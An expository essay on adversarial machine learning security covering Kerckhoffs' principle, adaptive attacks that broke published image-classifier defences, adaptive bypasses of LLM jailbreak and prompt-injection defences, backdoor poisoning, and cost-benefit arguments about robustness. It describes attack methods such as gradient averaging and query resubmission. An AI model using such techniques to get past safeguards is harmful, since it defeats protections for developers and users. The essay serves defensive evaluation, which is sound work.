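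Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning in their 2019 guide to evaluating defences. They argue that developers can't reasonably expect to keep a defence's method secret, even from attackers with only black-box access. Developers may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't learn anything about it by querying the system.

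Suppose a defence adds the same secret numbers to a classifier's scores every time, such as 0.3 to "stop" and −0.2 to "yield". An attacker who knows the original scores for one image can subtract them from the scores the service returns to find the secret numbers, then use those numbers to correct every later answer. A defence that draws new random numbers for each query doesn't have this weakness, because the numbers from one query can't be used to correct the next.

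### A trained model is not a key

A model's parameters meet neither condition. Changing a cryptographic key takes moments and makes the old one useless for new messages. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and attacks on the old version may still work on the new one.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defence that randomly switches off parts of a network and rejects images on which the answers vary too much. They built attacks on one network and tried them on another, trained on a different part of the data. On handwritten digits, 90% of the attacks still worked, and 98% did when the changes to the images were 15% larger.

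Retraining may help more against other attacks, because these had to work whichever parts of the network were switched off. That probably also helped them transfer to other networks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

Parameters also leak through a model's answers, as the $20 extraction of a commercial model's final layer showed.

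Kerckhoffs' principle works well in cryptography because good ciphers stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. Machine learning has no comparable defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Developers can therefore use the principle as a demanding test, but it doesn't show them how to build a model that passes.

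### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

The strongest evidence for assuming a well-informed attacker is that defences have often failed against one. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples against attackers who didn't know the detector existed, attackers who knew its type but not its parameters, and attackers who knew everything.

One defence gives a digit classifier an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trains it to use that label for altered images. It detected 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew everything treated "adversarial" as one more label to avoid and succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than those needed without the defence.

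Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the unaware attacker. Five added no robustness against the fully informed attacker.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and greatly reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the developers had tested their defence with an attack designed for a different one.

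One of the 13, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output jumps about and the gradient at any one point is almost useless. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over M = 20,000 random changes δ to the image. Leaving out a constant, the calculation is:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_j, y)$$

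The average smooths out the jumps and shows the direction in which the loss rises overall. The developers had combined their method with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 0.16%, far below the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

Another defence adds noise to an image and checks whether the network's scores shift suspiciously. Standard attacks leave the network either unusually confident or with scores that are unusually easy to change, and the detector looks for both signs. Its developers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image with a different label. This attack always fooled the classifier, and after they adjusted it further for the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

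The simplest attack required no changes to the image. One classifier used fresh random numbers for each query and got ordinary images wrong 5% to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one mistake. Carlini and colleagues' conditions allow defenders to keep fresh randomness secret, but it gives the attacker a new chance with every query. The developers could reduce the classifier's errors by averaging more random samples, though this would make its answers slower.

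Defences for language models have a similar record. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks could get past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Attackers can adapt to a defence without knowing the model's parameters. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for web-browsing AI agents against an attacker who can only query the defended agent, for up to ten rounds. In some cases the defence's output includes the reason for an alarm, which helps the attacker revise the next attempt.

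Adaptive attacks can now sometimes be automated, although Tramèr and colleagues argued that they "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own analysis. In Carlini and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, an AI agent that followed the steps a human expert would take broke some of the defences, while agents designed for other tasks broke none. Developers therefore can't count on an obscure product being safe just because attackers are unwilling to spend weeks studying it.

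Most of these experiments gave the attacker the model's parameters as well as knowledge of the defence. They are good evidence that the developers' claims were wrong, but they don't show how often an outsider would have succeeded.

### Do most companies need a robust model?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies would do better to use the most accurate model they can get and reduce the risk of attack in other ways. They compare the cost of mistakes by an ordinary model, on the left, with that of a robust one:

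$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p \;=\; (1-A+z)\left(c_n(1-p) + c_a p\right)$$

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary mistake, and cₐ is the cost of a successful attack.

Both sides make assumptions that favour the robust model. The left side assumes every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and the right side assumes attacks fool the robust model no more often than ordinary inputs do.

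If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the equation simplifies to z = pA. When a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The robust ImageNet models that Bunzel tested had lost 8.5 points of accuracy on average.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs often differ. A bank may recover some of the money it lends to an honest customer by mistake, whereas a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point is:

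$$z = \frac{rpA}{1 - p + rp}$$

With the same accuracy and rate of attack, the company could accept a loss of 8.7 points if r is 10, and 48 points if r is 100. The recommendation depends heavily on what attackers want and how much damage they can do. It also depends on how many attacks the robust model withstands. If it withstands only 60%, the acceptable loss when r is 10 falls to about 6 points.

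These figures leave out training compute, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to over 1,000 times higher for a robust model. That range seems too high for standard adversarial training, because with seven steps of PGD, each batch of images goes through the network about eight times instead of once.

Raff and colleagues also rate how realistic different attacks are for a typical company. They call white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could probably alter the patient's written record instead. They consider evasion by less-informed attackers realistic but poisoning unrealistic, and they ask why anyone would steal a model instead of building one.

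The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and some now look doubtful. The campaigns to distil Claude show that large companies do think copying is worth the trouble. Poisoning also looks more practical since Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

The argument for changing the rest of the system is stronger. In one fraud, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax office's face-recognition check and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest the office could have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys to sign their invoices. A more robust face-recognition model might not have helped, since the deepfakes were meant to look like the right people.

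Other measures include requiring a credit card to sign up, retraining regularly so that existing attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of the model's decisions. The company can also use these checks to estimate p, which it otherwise has to guess.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and for products that attackers can take apart at home. Cylance's malware detector was one such product, and they consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences in that case. They also expect the need for robustness to grow as companies fix their other weaknesses, which will eventually make adversarial attacks the easiest option.

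### Preparing for a weaker attacker

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against an attacker whose only surrogates are public models. This attacker doesn't have the target's parameters or training data, can't train a new surrogate and can't send many queries. The defence relies on the company running the target model to prevent other attacks by keeping the parameters secret and limiting queries.

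PubDef uses adversarial training, but the altered images come from three or four public models instead of the model being trained. These include ordinary models and models made robust in different ways. Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against 264 attacks, made by running 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under the most successful of these attacks.

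| Model | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained against white-box attacks | 63.0% | 36.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

On ImageNet, preparing for the weaker attacker added 15.6 points of accuracy on unaltered images and 26.8 points under transfer attacks. The test was fairly strict because it assumed the attacker would pick the best of the 264 attacks, most of which PubDef had not been trained on.

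The gain might be smaller for a company that can afford a more powerful model. RobustBench's most robust ImageNet model is also 78.6% accurate on unaltered images, and it remains 59.7% accurate under white-box attack. The comparison is rough because PubDef used an older, simpler architecture.

If an attacker obtains PubDef's parameters, PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 1,000 queries also reduced its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the model trained against white-box attacks. Adding random noise to the inputs raised these accuracies to 79.8% and 78.9%, respectively, but made PubDef about seven percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. An attacker who knew about the noise might partly overcome it with more queries.

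An attacker with enough money could also collect data and train a private surrogate, which Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge might get past the defence.

### When hiding a defence helps

Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the parameters stay secret. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ask whether a company should also hide that it has defended its model. They treat this as a two-player game in which the defender deploys either an ordinary or a defended model, and the attacker builds a transfer attack on either an ordinary or a defended surrogate.

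The attacker never sees the target model's parameters or queries the model. If the defender keeps the choice secret, both players choose without knowing the other's choice. If the defender announces it, the attacker can take it into account when choosing the surrogate.

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate matched the target. For one ImageNet attack, called VNI-FGSM, the target's average error rates were:

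| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces the choice does best by defending the model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by choosing at random, with a probability q of deploying the ordinary model. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

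$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Defending the model lowers it far more, by almost 22 points if the attacker knows the choice in both cases.

Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Differences this small could easily change with a different set of models.

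The defender can also get this benefit without hiding its strategy. It could publish the 21.5% figure and keep only the result of each random draw secret. Knowing the figure wouldn't help the attacker, whose expected success would be the same with either surrogate. Kerckhoffs' principle requires that a secret be easy to replace, and the defender can replace this one by drawing again. In practice, though, an attacker who could query the model might find out which version was running.

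The experiments also show why tests should include attackers who know about a defence. On CIFAR-10, the best attack using ordinary surrogates raised the defended models' average error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. Researchers who tested defended models only with ordinary surrogates had therefore greatly underestimated the danger.

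### Testing, publishing and spending

A developer can test a model against a fully informed attacker without assuming one in every other decision. Such a white-box test estimates the worst case and can also reveal rare failures that have nothing to do with attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a deliberate search might find one quickly.

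The test should still suit its purpose. Carlini and colleagues note that a spam filter facing outsiders needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system facing the worst case. A customer considering a model like PubDef would want to see both its 63% accuracy under transfer attacks and its 0% accuracy under white-box attacks.

Deciding what to publish is harder, because openness helps defenders as well as attackers. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this trade-off for computer systems in general, with well-meaning researchers who report the flaws they find and criminals who exploit them. Examining a closed system takes more effort than examining an open one, and criminals are more willing to make that effort because they usually have more to gain. Park and Park prove that, if enough people are looking for flaws, criminals are more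 likely to find one first in a closed system than in an open one.

This argument relies on developers fixing the flaws that researchers report. It works well for letting outsiders examine an email assistant's filters and permissions, which the developer can fix, but it is weaker for publishing a model's parameters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against their attack. A company that published its model's parameters would immediately give attackers the gradient, and might never be able to fix the weaknesses that researchers found.

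A company can also be fairly open without publishing parameters. Park and Park's idea of openness includes good documentation, payments for reported flaws and a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

A company with a limited budget has to consider how likely attackers are to get its model's parameters. A carmaker puts its sign reader in every car it sells, so it should expect somebody to extract the model and would be unwise to rely on PubDef. A company that runs an image filter on its own servers has a better chance of keeping the parameters secret.

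PubDef's ImageNet results allow a rough calculation for that company. Suppose the model trained against white-box attacks kept its 36.2% accuracy even when attackers had its parameters, which is generous. PubDef would still be more accurate under attack on average if fewer than 43% of attacks came from people with its parameters:

$$63.0\% \times (1 - 0.43) \approx 36\%$$

That share might be close to zero for years and then jump to nearly 100% in a day if somebody posted the parameters online. A company that relies on PubDef should therefore have another model ready or be prepared to switch the filter off.
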